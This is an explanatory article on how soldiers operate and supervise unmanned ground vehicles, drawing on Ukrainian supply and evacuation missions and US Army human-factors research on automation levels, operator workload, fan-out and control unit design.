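# Operating and supervising military robots in the field: control units, intervention and trust

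## What it means to run a military robot from a control unit

A military ground robot, also called an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a land vehicle with no one aboard. Most of the robots in service depend on a soldier at a control unit, who either drives the robot from a distance or watches it carry out instructions and corrects it. Much of the recent experience comes from Ukraine, where both armies use robots to carry supplies to the front.

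Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows one such supply run by Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard. In the evening, mechanics load a Tarhan, which is roughly a box on wheels, onto a trailer behind a pickup. An hour down the road, the pickup collects a chief sergeant with the call sign Demon. Soldiers stack nearly 200 kilograms of food, water and ammunition on the robot, put on body armour, and drive to the launch site. Demon phones the operator, call sign Hornet, who is dozens of kilometres away, and waves at the robot's camera. A minute later, the Tarhan rolls off the trailer and down a dirt track at about eight kilometres an hour, in the dark, over snow and ice. Hornet steers it using the camera picture until soldiers at the forward position collect the load.

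Running a military robot takes a soldier, the machine, a control unit and a link between them. The link carries pictures to the soldier and commands to the robot. It may be a plain radio, but front-line units are also trying wi-fi mesh networks, Starlink satellite terminals and mobile-phone networks, using several in parallel, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025). The operator control unit, or OCU, is the device through which the soldier sees what the robot senses and sends it commands. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the summary of a workshop for the US Army, defines it broadly as the interface by which an operator controls a remote vehicle. Ukraine's defence ministry lists a control panel, ground stations, a protected laptop and a tablet with navigation, along with the radios, antennas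 and repeaters that keep them connected, in Ukrinform's *MoD reveals tasks performed by robotic systems on front line*.

### Steering and supervising

Hornet's run was teleoperation, in which a person steers every movement by continuous remote control. *Human-Robot Interface*, a 2006 review from the US Army Research Laboratory by Chen, Haas and colleagues, places teleoperation at one end of a range, with full autonomy at the other. It divides the operator's difficulties into remote perception (working out from a screen what a distant place is like) and remote manipulation (acting on that place, which in the review's scheme includes driving through it).

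In supervisory control, a person gives a machine instructions, watches it carry them out and corrects it. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an example from November 2026, when Ukraine's 2nd Shostka Regiment scanned a route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map from the scan. The regiment's robot then drove almost 20 kilometres of the route with no one steering, while the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. Being free to watch for threats is the main gain over Hornet's way of working, in which steering takes up most of the operator's attention. However, following a route scanned beforehand is much easier than finding a way across unknown ground.

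Most robots that can drive themselves still need some teleoperation. At the workshop that the National Research Council summarised, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory described 600 kilometres of runs by experimental vehicles. They covered 93 percent of the distance on their own at one site and 96 percent at an urban one. Measured by time, the share was only about 88 percent, and each human intervention lasted one to three minutes. The gap between the two measures makes sense if people stepped in where the going was slowest. (Researchers grade the ground between full manual control and full autonomy as levels of automation.)

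### The supervisor's five tasks

The standard account of what a supervisor does comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, another Army laboratory review, set out Sheridan's five tasks in the order in which they normally occur:

1. **Plan.** Before the automation starts, the supervisor works out the course of action. For a supply run that means a route, an hour and a load. In an Associated Press report that Newsday carried in September 2025, a soldier with the call sign Akim first flies a drone along the route to look for obstacles and mines.
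2. **Instruct.** The supervisor tells the machine to do the task in a particular manner. The plan has to become something a computer can execute, such as a series of points on a map.
3. **Monitor.** The supervisor watches to be sure that the task goes as planned.
4. **Intervene.** When it does not, the supervisor adjusts or corrects the machine. This can be as small as moving one point on the route. If it returns the robot to teleoperation, it is a takeover.
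5. **Learn.** The supervisor uses the outcome to plan the next run better. Akim's platoon can lose three or four robots in a week, and it has tried welding cages onto the machines and fixing rollers in front of them to detect mines.

The cycle may repeat many times within a mission. Chen and colleagues add that how much the soldier has to monitor and intervene depends on how well the soldier planned and instructed. A badly chosen route requires more attention later, when the soldier may have little to spare.

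Sheridan's list fits Hornet's run less well. A soldier who is teleoperating plans beforehand and learns afterwards, but instructs, monitors and corrects all at once by steering continuously. These three become separate tasks only when the robot can go on for a while by itself.

### Who does what

Sheridan's list sorts the work by task, while Jean Scholtz, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorted the people by role. *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) examines what information humans and robots need at each level of interaction. According to a 2006 review by Chen and colleagues, Scholtz and a co-author started with three roles, supervisor, operator and peer, then separated the mechanic from the operator and divided peers into teammates and bystanders. Khartiia's run included people in nearly all of these roles.

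| Role | What the person does | In the Tarhan's supply run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | Oversees the work and steps in when necessary | The company commander, who plans missions at a laptop |
| Operator | Manipulates, configures and programs the robot | Hornet, at the controls |
| Mechanic | Resolves technical and hardware faults | The workshop crew, who fit communication modules and test the robot |
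| Teammate | Works in a team with the robot | Demon and the soldiers who load it |
| Bystander | Has no direct part in the robot's work and no formal training on it | Anyone the robot passes on the track |

A wounded soldier riding out on an evacuation robot is hard to classify. Like a bystander, the soldier may have no training on the robot and no say in where it goes, but no one has more at stake in the drive. Akim's platoon commander told the Associated Press that some of the wounded refuse to travel that way because it is dangerous.

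One person can also fill several roles. Under the Ukrainian ministry's description of the operator's job, the same soldier is responsible for the robot's departure and return, for monitoring and analysing its work, and for ensuring it gets timely maintenance. In Scholtz's terms, that soldier is at least an operator and a mechanic, and also does part of the supervisor's work.

Accounts from several crews, taken together, show how people shift between the roles of supervisor, mechanic, operator and monitor during a mission. A supervisor first decides what the mission will be. The crew that Asia Times visited could not go ahead with an evacuation and turned to a supply run instead. Someone then prepares the robot as a mechanic and takes the controls as operator. When enemy drones appear along the way, the crew may have to wait. Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings* describes pilots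 who regularly sit for hours until the drones have left. With nothing to steer, the operator becomes a monitor, and deciding when to move again takes a supervisor's judgement. If the robot sinks into the mud, someone has to work as a mechanic in the open. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to free a stuck machine. They recall cleaning one off and getting it forward two metres at a time.

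Monitors and supervisors both spend long periods looking at a screen, but their roles differ. A monitor watches the robot's progress to notice when something goes wrong. A supervisor also plans, gives instructions, and has the authority to change or stop the task. On Akim's supply runs, the ground robot has no camera of its own. Akim has the best view of it, through a drone overhead, while a second soldier steers with a joystick. This works only if the two can talk quickly, because a monitor who spots a mine can protect the robot only by stopping it or reaching someone who can.

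Chen and colleagues warn that when automation shuts the human out of decisions and actions, monitoring becomes a vigilance task, which can lead to complacency and then mistakes.

### What the robots do now

Remote-controlled fighting vehicles date back to at least the Second World War, when the German army used the Goliath, a miniature tank controlled by wire. In recent decades the United States, Israel, Britain and China have built modern types for combat engineering and other jobs. The number in use has grown since 2025.

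Bomb disposal is among the oldest jobs for teleoperated military robots. Chen and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which expert operators of bomb-disposal machines complained about their black-and-white video. Armies also use teleoperated robots for reconnaissance and for detecting or removing hazardous materials. The Ukrainian Land Forces' *Unmanned and Robotic Systems* adds laying mines, clearing mines and setting up obstacles to these uses.

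In Ukraine, though, supply is the main job of ground robots. Trucks, then pickups, then motorcycles used to bring loads forward in smaller and smaller lots, and soldiers carried them the last stretch on foot. Drones have made that stretch deadly. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. The brigade has its own robot battalion, so these proportions may not hold everywhere. In 2025 a Ukrainian officer put supply and evacuation at 47 percent of robot missions across the forces.

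Casualty evacuation is slower and riskier than supply. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot, which took 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way. A drone hit it and the link dropped for a time, but the wounded soldier survived. In another case Bidochko describes, a soldier had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back.

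Combat gets most of the publicity. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) recounts how remote operators killed a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya, using three aerial drones and two ground robots that each carried a large-calibre machine gun.

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of missions. It stood at just over 2,900 in November 2025, according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives 7,511 for January 2026, 11,028 for April, 16,664 for June and 25,143 for August. The ministry reported 28,491 for September, and Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, has 31,398 for October. November brought 31,769, about one mission every 82 seconds, and took the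 total for eleven months to 203,019, as УНН's *Понад 200 тисяч місій за 11 місяців* (2026) reported on December 8. (The ministry has since revised some months by a handful of missions.)

Growth slowed from 26 percent between July and August to about 1 percent between October and November. Weather may be part of the reason. An operator in the 33rd Brigade says a battery rated for 20 kilometres drains much faster in deep mud and snow.

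These figures cover supply and evacuation, not combat missions. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment, so they have good reason to log every one. Specialists from Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, check the entries, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. But the count leaves out failed runs and robots that never came back. Losses seem to vary a lot. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal of two robots lost in 60 missions, a far better record than that of Akim's platoon in a bad week. The count also doesn't show how many of the robots drove themselves for any part of the way.

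The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, UNITED24 Media reports, and the ministry wanted to contract 25,000 machines in the first half of the year. By July it had contracts for more than 22,000 for 2026, according to *Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian government's newspaper, Урядовий кур'єр. Russia's fleet is harder to estimate, though two Ukrainian counts both imply thousands of machines. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*.

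### Extending a soldier's reach

People often describe such a robot as extending a soldier's reach, and for teleoperation the phrase is close to literal. Demon used to carry supplies to the front himself. Now Hornet moves the same load along the same kind of track from dozens of kilometres back, using a screen and controls. The soldier still sets the purpose and makes the judgements, but from a distance. "Every time a drone or a robot does something," Akim told the Associated Press, "it means one of our fighters doesn't have to." Bidochko points out that robots across the whole Ukrainian fleet mostly extend soldiers' labour, not their firepower. The idea of extended reach fits the Shostka regiment's self-driving robot less well, because the soldiers had handed over the steering and had to trust the machine to keep to the road. Even in teleoperation, the soldier can't see everything around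 the robot. The 33rd Brigade's operator has only one forward camera. "We only see the road," he says. "We cannot see what is in the sky."

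## Choosing how much to steer and how many people to assign

It makes sense for a crew to decide how to control a robot on each leg of a mission, because conditions can change along the route. The first kilometres of a supply route may follow a firm track with a good signal, and the last few hundred metres may run through a treeline full of branches and craters. There are three main options. In teleoperation, a soldier steers all the way. With waypoints, the soldier marks points on a map and the robot drives from one to the next. In supervised self-driving, the robot also keeps itself on the road and drives around obstacles while someone watches. The choice affects the size of the crew, because a soldier who is steering one robot continuously can't look after a second.

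### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often describe such choices with a ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It grades how a person and a computer share a decision. Chen and colleagues set it out in general terms in their 2010 review, but it is easier to follow with one decision in mind. Suppose that a tree has fallen across the track:

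| Level | How the person and the computer share the decision | What happens at the fallen tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, whatever the person wants | The robot drives round, and the operator has no way to stop it |
| 9 | The computer acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | The robot drives round, and a message may or may not appear |
| 8 | The computer acts, and reports only on request | The robot drives round, and the operator finds out by asking |
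| 7 | The computer acts, then reports as necessary | The robot drives round, then shows the detour on the screen |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The screen shows a detour and a countdown |
| 5 | The computer acts once the person approves | The robot waits for the operator to accept the detour |
| 4 | The computer proposes one option | The screen shows one detour, and the operator drives it |
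| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two or three detours |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The screen marks every gap wide enough to drive through |
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The operator studies the camera picture and steers |

A teleoperated machine like Hornet's Tarhan works at level 1. The self-driving robots that Ukrainian units tried in 2026 fit best at about level 7 when they steer around an obstacle, because they act first and the operator then sees the result. A person still picks their route, which is closer to level 1.

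A single automation rating for a whole robot is not much use, because a designer can automate one stage of a task heavily and leave another to the soldier. Parasuraman and colleagues based the scale on four stages of handling information, which are acquiring it, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. When a soldier sets waypoints, the soldier analyses the information and selects the action, and the computer only carries it out. Waypoint control is therefore near the bottom of a scale of decision automation, even though nobody is touching the controls as the robot moves.

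The middle of the scale suits decisions that come up rarely and can wait a few seconds, such as which of two tracks to take at a fork. It works poorly for steering, because approving every swerve saves the operator little effort over driving with the joystick.

If a level 7 robot loses its connection, it can't report a detour and its operator can't overrule one. Until the connection returns, the robot effectively operates at level 10.

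Chen and colleagues advise choosing a level that keeps the operator's workload challenging but manageable and leaves enough situation awareness for the task (knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next). This advice is hard to apply in advance because the workload on a given stretch depends on the ground and the enemy. This is one more reason to plan by legs and expect to change the plan.

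### Twenty kilometres with little steering

On 28 October 2026, the Khartiia corps' Lava regiment, which specialises in unmanned systems, announced a supply run by a robot in the Kharkiv sector. The robot drove itself for 93 percent of the 20-kilometre route and an operator steered for the other 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). The drive of almost 20 kilometres that Mukhina described in late November appears to be the same one. If so, Lava carried it out, not the 2nd Shostka Regiment, whose robot is in the article's photograph.

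A different robot first travelled the route with a lidar, an instrument that measures distances with laser pulses, according to 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026). Software turned the measurements into a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The supply robot then followed the model while its cameras detected the road, the verges and any obstacles. Its software made the manoeuvring decisions, and the operator could adjust the route or set a speed for each stretch.

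The operator took over in front of dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). For the rest of the route, the operator was free to look for mines, ambushes and FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot flies using an onboard camera. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, says the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher.

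Freeing an operator's attention helps only if the operator has something else to watch. The 33rd Brigade's operator would gain little from having both hands free, with only one forward camera and no view of the sky. A dispatcher watching for drones needs a wider view than the robot's own, for example from an aerial drone.

The regiment itself reported the 93 percent figure, which comes from one run on a route it had prepared. According to InternetUA, difficult ground and barriers mean the software can so far manage only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes on average. That could mean a share of each route's length or a share of all routes, but either way people still have a lot of driving to do.

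Preparing the route has a price as well. On active parts of the front, a ground robot usually lasts three or four missions. If a scanning trip is about as dangerous as a supply trip, it uses up a quarter to a third of a machine's expected life before any cargo has moved. The scan is worth that only if several supply runs follow the same route, and if shelling doesn't change the route too much in between. (The live cameras help with the second problem.)

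Another Ukrainian brigade has tried a system that finds more of its route as it drives. In late August 2026, the 429th Achilles brigade sent out TerMIT robots with a navigation module called AI KIT on a route that took 17 hours, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off the road, AI KIT looks for a way through or for tracks left by other vehicles, then assesses whether the robot can follow them. It uses an obstacle's size and nature to judge whether the path is blocked, and doesn't need to recognise the obstacle as a fallen tree or a wrecked vehicle. At night, it uses a thermal camera. If the robot can't go on, it follows a preset procedure.

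Tencore, which makes the system, calls this 17-hour mission the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. Katola (2026) points out in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that on 11 November the company had said only that it was "maybe" the first. For staffing, the claimed duration matters more. No one can steer attentively for 17 hours, so a crew without self-driving would need at least two or three drivers in shifts. Tencore told Militarnyi how long the mission lasted but not how many times a person had to step in, so it is impossible to say how many drivers AI KIT saved.

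### When to steer and when to supervise

Teleoperation depends on a steady connection because the operator steers by pictures sent over it. Gaps in the picture and latency (the delay between the robot and the screen) make driving harder. Self-driving reduces this dependence, which is a large part of its appeal in Ukraine. Lava's trial was meant to prepare robots for places where the link is unstable or missing. But a weak link also takes away the supervisor's view, so a crew that switches to self-driving because the picture keeps freezing gives up much of the supervision for that leg.

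Units seem willing to accept that. Tencore is working on robots that can keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS. It told Militarnyi that this is the capability it still needs to carry out most of the missions requested of it.

Poor connections also harm the decisions of supervisors who don't steer. Cassenti and Schaefer, in *Robotics Operator Manager ACT-R Model and Validation*, review an experiment in which 16 civilian employees played a manager of robot operators. The participants sent robots to inspect suspected explosives along a convoy's path, then decided whether to divert the convoy. On half the trials, the researchers limited the bandwidth, which delayed images and distorted video. On those trials, participants judged less accurately, requested fewer images and videos, and trusted the network less.

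Lava's robot needed a driver in dense vegetation, which also weakens radio signals. Teleoperation may therefore work worst on the leg that most needs it. Sometimes it is best to take a different route, even if it is longer.

What the robot carries should also matter. A unit that expects to lose a machine after three or four missions already accepts a high risk to the water and ammunition on board, and imperfect software may not add much to that risk. With a wounded soldier on board, the same mistake could kill someone. Lava started with supplies and plans to move on to evacuation next, which is the right order. The kind of mistake matters too. An operator can take over when the robot stops at a bush it could have driven through, losing only a minute, but can't remotely recover a robot that has tipped into a crater.

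According to Militarnyi, the TerMIT robot can already unload its cargo automatically, but no customer has asked for it to do so without a connection. Units may want a person to confirm the delivery, or it may just be that soldiers are usually there to take the load.

The last consideration is what else the soldier has to do. In a 2009 experiment by Chen and Joyner, participants acted as a vehicle's gunner, finding and firing on targets, while teleoperating a ground robot, monitoring one, or managing a semi-autonomous one, depending on the condition. They also occasionally had to communicate with a simulated gunner crew. Chen and colleagues report that doing several complex tasks at once overloaded the participants and worsened their performance. When the robot had some autonomy, participants could concentrate on the harder tasks and intervene only when necessary.

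That supports giving a self-driving robot to a soldier with other duties, but it doesn't show that such a soldier can do everything well. In a 2012 study by Cassenti and colleagues, participants searched for things with a semi-autonomous robot while doing sums with single-digit numbers and answers, and even these simple sums hurt their performance. The two findings are compatible because Chen and Joyner compared a semi-autonomous robot with more demanding ways of running one, while Cassenti's group looked at how a second task affects someone already running a semi-autonomous robot. Automation reduces the operator's work but still leaves a considerable amount.

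Here is how a crew might apply all this to an imaginary 12-kilometre supply run:

| Leg | Conditions | Control | What the operator does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 8 km | Scanned track, good link | Supervised self-driving | Watches for drones and mines |
| Next 2 km | Open field, weak link, no scan | Waypoints, at low speed | Checks the position whenever the picture returns |
| Next 1.5 km | Treeline, usable link | Teleoperation | Steers, and does nothing else |
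| Last 500 m | Friendly soldiers nearby | Teleoperation | Steers while a second person talks to the soldiers |

This plan is weakest in the open field. A robot that only follows waypoints can't detect a fresh crater, so a crew would be much better off with aerial pictures of the field.

### How reliable the automation has to be

Unreliable automated driving can be worse than no automation. A common rule of thumb is that automation that is right only 60 to 70 percent of the time may bring no benefit. In 2007, Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of many experiments on automated aids for diagnosis and found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70 percent.

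A computer that proposes paths around obstacles saves the operator time only if it is right often enough. Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds to steer past an obstacle by hand and 6 seconds to check a proposed path. If the computer is right 60 percent of the time, the operator spends 6 seconds checking each path, plus 10 seconds steering by hand in 40 percent of cases. The average is 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 seconds, which is no faster than always steering by hand. At 90 percent reliability, the average drops to 7 seconds.

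The break-even point depends on how long checking takes. If checking takes a two-second glance, an aid that is right 60 percent of the time brings the average down to 6 seconds and is well worth having. A threshold from experiments on diagnosis therefore doesn't transfer directly to steering a robot. An operator can easily see a bad path across an open field, but may not notice one through tall grass until the robot is stuck.

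The calculation also assumes that people check. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated system with an automated aid that occasionally misdiagnosed faults. The aid improved their performance in diagnosing faults and responding to messages, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who used the most automated version also did worse when they had to go back to working by hand. Manzey's group recommended medium levels of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills.

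Lava's operators need to maintain their driving skills, but a driver who takes over only for the worst 7 percent of a route gets little practice, all of it on difficult ground.

The 93 percent and the 20 to 30 percent from Ukraine can't simply be compared with the 70 percent threshold, because they measure how much of the driving the software did, not how often it was right. A robot that drives a quarter of the route and stops safely whenever its software has low confidence can be more useful than one that drives nearly all of it but occasionally makes a high-confidence error and enters a minefield.

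### How many robots one person can run

One soldier might be able to run several robots if each needs less steering. Kopach wants one operator to supervise a group of supply and combat robots. The usual way to estimate how many robots an operator can handle is to compare how long each one needs attention with how long it can work without it. According to Cassenti and Schaefer, Goodrich and Olsen argued in 2003 that operators can neglect a robot and do other things for as long as its autonomous mode is reliable enough.

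Neglect time, or NT, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, or IT, is how long the operator then has to spend on it before it can safely be left again. Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one operator can run:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT

A full cycle for one robot lasts IT + NT. The operator is busy only for IT and can spend the rest on other robots. If a robot needs 30 seconds of interaction and can then run for 90, the cycle lasts 120 seconds. The operator can fit four 30-second interactions into that time, so the fan-out is four. On rougher ground, the neglect time might fall to 10 seconds. The cycle is then 40 seconds and the fan-out is 40 / 30, or about 1.3, so the operator can handle only one robot and has 10 seconds to spare in each cycle. In teleoperation the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is close to one.

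One operator can run at most four such robots, and a crew would be unwise to plan for that many. Running four leaves the operator no spare time in the cycle, and two robots may need help at once. One then has to wait, and in Ukraine a robot standing still in the open is an easy target for a drone.

The operator also needs time to get their bearings after switching robots. If that takes 10 seconds, each visit lasts 40 seconds and the fan-out falls from 4 to 3.25. Other duties reduce the fan-out more. A soldier who can give only half their time to robots can run two with the longer neglect time, but with the shorter one the fan-out is 0.67, so the soldier can't keep even one robot moving properly.

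The formula gives much bigger numbers for some real vehicles. The experimental vehicles that Shoemaker described to the National Research Council drove themselves about 88 percent of the time, which gives a fan-out of about eight. The fan-out for Lava's run would be about 14 if the robot kept the same speed throughout.

Nobody should assign 14 robots to one soldier on that basis, because although Lava's robot needed no driver for most of the route, someone still had to watch for drones, mines and ambushes. Neglect time depends on the enemy as well as the software. If one person has to watch for threats around every robot, better steering will not raise the fan-out much above one or two. Raising it further would take a separate lookout or software that can also spot threats.

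In the research, people could supervise the most machines at once when the machines needed very little help. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants redirected missiles in flight while messages interrupted them. They could handle 16 missiles before their performance declined, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers, but under time pressure they often chose a missile that was good enough instead of the best one. Other studies that Chen and colleagues cite found lower limits for aircraft, and the limit fell as operators had to do more by hand. The missile result is a poor guide to how many ground robots one person can supervise, because ground robots face many more obstacles and can get stuck.

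### One vehicle under attack

In the early 2000s, as part of its Future Combat Systems programme, the US Army ran an unmanned combat demonstration to measure soldiers' workload when remotely operating an armed reconnaissance ground vehicle. The demonstration had three phases, which went from a simulated to a virtual environment. According to the 2006 review by Chen and colleagues, one soldier could realistically run several vehicles when things were calm, but only one during an attack.

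The fan-out formula would predict this. An attack shortens neglect time, because a route that was safe a minute ago may not be safe now. It also lengthens interaction time, because the soldier has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. If interaction time doubles from 30 to 60 seconds and neglect time falls from 90 to 15 seconds, the fan-out drops from 4 to 1.25.

The result may understate or overstate what soldiers can manage. They had no tactics designed for unmanned vehicles and used those they knew for crewed vehicles, so they might have managed more with better procedures. The reconnaissance vehicle also had many functions, which gave its operator more to do than a supply robot would. But the attacks were virtual, and real ones could be harder to handle.

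Still, the pattern is a serious problem for an army that wants to save on operators. Robots on the same route are likely to come under attack at the same time. A soldier who was comfortably supervising four will then have time for only one, leaving the other three unsupervised when they most need help. An army that plans for several robots per soldier has to decide in advance what those three will do. They might drive to the nearest cover and wait, or other operators might take them over, though keeping operators in reserve would reduce some of the saving.

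### The crew behind one robot

The research that Cassenti and Schaefer review suggests assigning more people to each robot. The recommended teams are two people for each ground robot, three plus a safety officer for a drone, and three for a ground robot and a drone working together. Cassenti's group concluded from the experiment with sums that one person should run only one robot at a time and do as little else as possible.

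According to Murphy and Burke, whose 2010 work Cassenti and Schaefer also cite, which jobs one person can combine depends largely on what each job requires them to look at. Akim's platoon is consistent with this. It assigns the aerial view and the steering to two different soldiers, and because each job needs continuous attention, one person would have difficulty doing both. The platoon has one person fewer than the recommendation for mixed teams calls for.

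The crew also includes everyone who plans the mission and prepares, loads and launches the robot, so it can be large. AlterEgo, a ground-robot battalion in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade, has brought back more than a hundred wounded and dead. Its chief engineer, Andrii Fonta, told LB.ua (2026) that it takes thirty people to keep one robot working. Part of the job is fixing robots that were not ready for use when they left the factory.

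If each robot needs thirty people, increasing fan-out saves little labor. Having one operator run four robots instead of one would save three quarters of an operator per robot, or 2.5 percent of the thirty. More reliable machines that need fewer mechanics could easily save more. Fonta's figure is one engineer's estimate, and some of the thirty presumably work on several robots in turn, but the operator would be a small part of the total even if the true number were ten.

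Even so, operators may be the scarcest people in the crew, because they need training and have to concentrate for hours. Kopach expects widespread self-driving to let the same personnel carry out more missions, which is more realistic than expecting a much smaller crew.

Cassenti and Schaefer propose adding a person to deal with the shortage of attention. This robotics operator manager, a platoon-level officer, would decide which robots to send, where and when, but would not drive any of them. Each operator would concentrate on one machine. Khartiia's company commander already does something similar, planning missions at a laptop while Hornet steers.

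## The operator control unit: what it shows, what it commands and what it costs the soldier

Hornet's only sources of information about the track ahead are the control unit and what Demon can say over the phone. According to the 2006 review by Chen and colleagues, a typical unit has panels for the camera view and other sensor data, the commands already issued, the robot's condition and a map. The soldier also needs a display of the link's state and controls for driving, working the arm, changing mode and stopping.

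### Reading the screen

From the video, the soldier has to judge whether the robot can get through what lies ahead. That means knowing which way the camera points. An operator who turns the camera to look at something and forgets to turn it back will steer by a picture that no longer matches the robot's direction. Mud, moisture and obstacles also often block the lens, so a second camera is worth having even if it is a poor one. (The picture's width and smoothness matter too.)

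The map shows where the robot is, where it should go, and things the camera can't, such as a minefield round the next bend. Without it, an operator can take the wrong fork and not notice for several minutes. A map that shows the wrong position may be worse, because the operator has no reason to doubt it. Jamming and false satellite signals make this a real risk in Ukraine. Droid Box, a control system from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, checks positioning data for anomalies, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry Clears Droid Box UGV Control System for Military Use*.

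Health readings cover the battery, the motors, the robot's tilt and any faults. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that got stuck on a metal rod while searching the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001. Its operator had only the video and couldn't work out what was wrong. A jammed track and soft mud look much the same on a screen because the picture stops moving in both cases. More power might free the robot from mud, but it could burn out a motor if the track has jammed.

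Faults like these used to be common. A 2004 review by Carlson and Murphy, cited by Chen and colleagues, covered 15 ground robots across 10 studies and found that they typically ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. The parts that move the robot or act on things failed most often, for example when a rock lodged in a track. Those robots are more than twenty years old, so the figure is a poor guide to current machines.

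A soldier can easily overlook link status because a frozen picture of an empty road looks exactly like a live one. The control unit should show how old the latest picture is and which connection is carrying it. Droid Box supports six independent channels, including mobile-phone networks and Starlink, and their delays can differ a lot.

The panel of issued commands is useful, especially if it shows which ones the robot has received, because commands may not be getting through even when the picture is good. Without the panel, an operator who sees no response to a turn command may send it again. If both commands arrive when the link recovers, the robot may turn twice as far as intended.

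### Driving, changing mode and stopping

Driving controls range from joysticks, wheels and pedals to touchscreens. Haladei (2025) reports in *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones* that operators of robots with Droid Box can use a tablet or a gamepad. Whatever the device, the soldier needs fine control at low speed, even with cold or gloved hands. If the controls are too coarse, the robot overshoots and the operator overcorrects.

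An arm is harder to control than the tracks because it has more joints than a gamepad has sticks. Many controllers therefore use the same sticks for driving and for the arm, with a switch between the two. The switch has to make the current mode obvious, because a bomb-disposal soldier who thinks the sticks are moving the arm when they are moving the tracks can drive the robot into the bomb.

The stop control should work with one action in every mode and be hard to set off by accident. Ukrainian soldiers complained that driving one machine toggled its safety cut-off switch, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. A robot that keeps stopping in the open endangers anyone who has to go out and restart it. Soldiers also need to know what the stop control does, because cutting all power may halt the tracks but let the arm drop whatever it is holding.

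### From a suitcase to a crew station

Control units come in several forms, partly because some need far more computing power than a soldier can carry. At the 2004 workshop that the National Research Council summarised, Army developers were working on interfaces for a 17-inch screen, a 12-inch tablet and a pocket computer, the last with similar functions to the first. Each form has its costs:

| Form | What it offers | What it costs |
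| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitcase or laptop station | A large screen and room for full-size controls | The operator can't easily move with the team |
| Handheld controller or tablet | Quick to set up, and familiar to anyone who plays video games | A small screen, and both hands are busy |
| Worn unit | The operator stays with the team and has free hands between tasks | Extra weight, and exposure while looking at the screen |
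| Vehicle crew station | Several screens, steady power and some armour | A vehicle and its crew, and controls that are harder to use on the move |

The US Army's Common Robotic System-Individual (CRS-I) is a small tracked robot for soldiers on foot. It has an arm and up to six cameras, and its controller can also run some other robots. The Army wanted the robot to weigh less than 25 pounds (11 kilograms) without its arm or other payloads. The version that Pennsylvania National Guard soldiers trained on in 2022 weighed 32 pounds, according to *Pennsylvania Guard Soldiers Train with new Robotic System* (Rhen, 2022). That was still about half the weight of the older TALON robot, which one of the soldiers, Antonio Santiago, described as a "big hunk of metal" to carry 20 or 30 hours into a mission.

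The training lasted two days. On the second day, each soldier set up the robot and drove it round a timed course, picking up a dummy grenade on the way and dropping it in a box.

A larger robot, the Centaur, weighs about 160 pounds (73 kilograms), and US forces have ordered more than 1,800, according to Mönch's *MTRS Inc II Most Widely Produced Robot in Service*. Bomb-disposal teams are its main users. Joint Base San Antonio ran training on it from 8 to 12 March. The training covered set-up, radio and fibre-optic control, driving, handling objects, cameras and maintenance.

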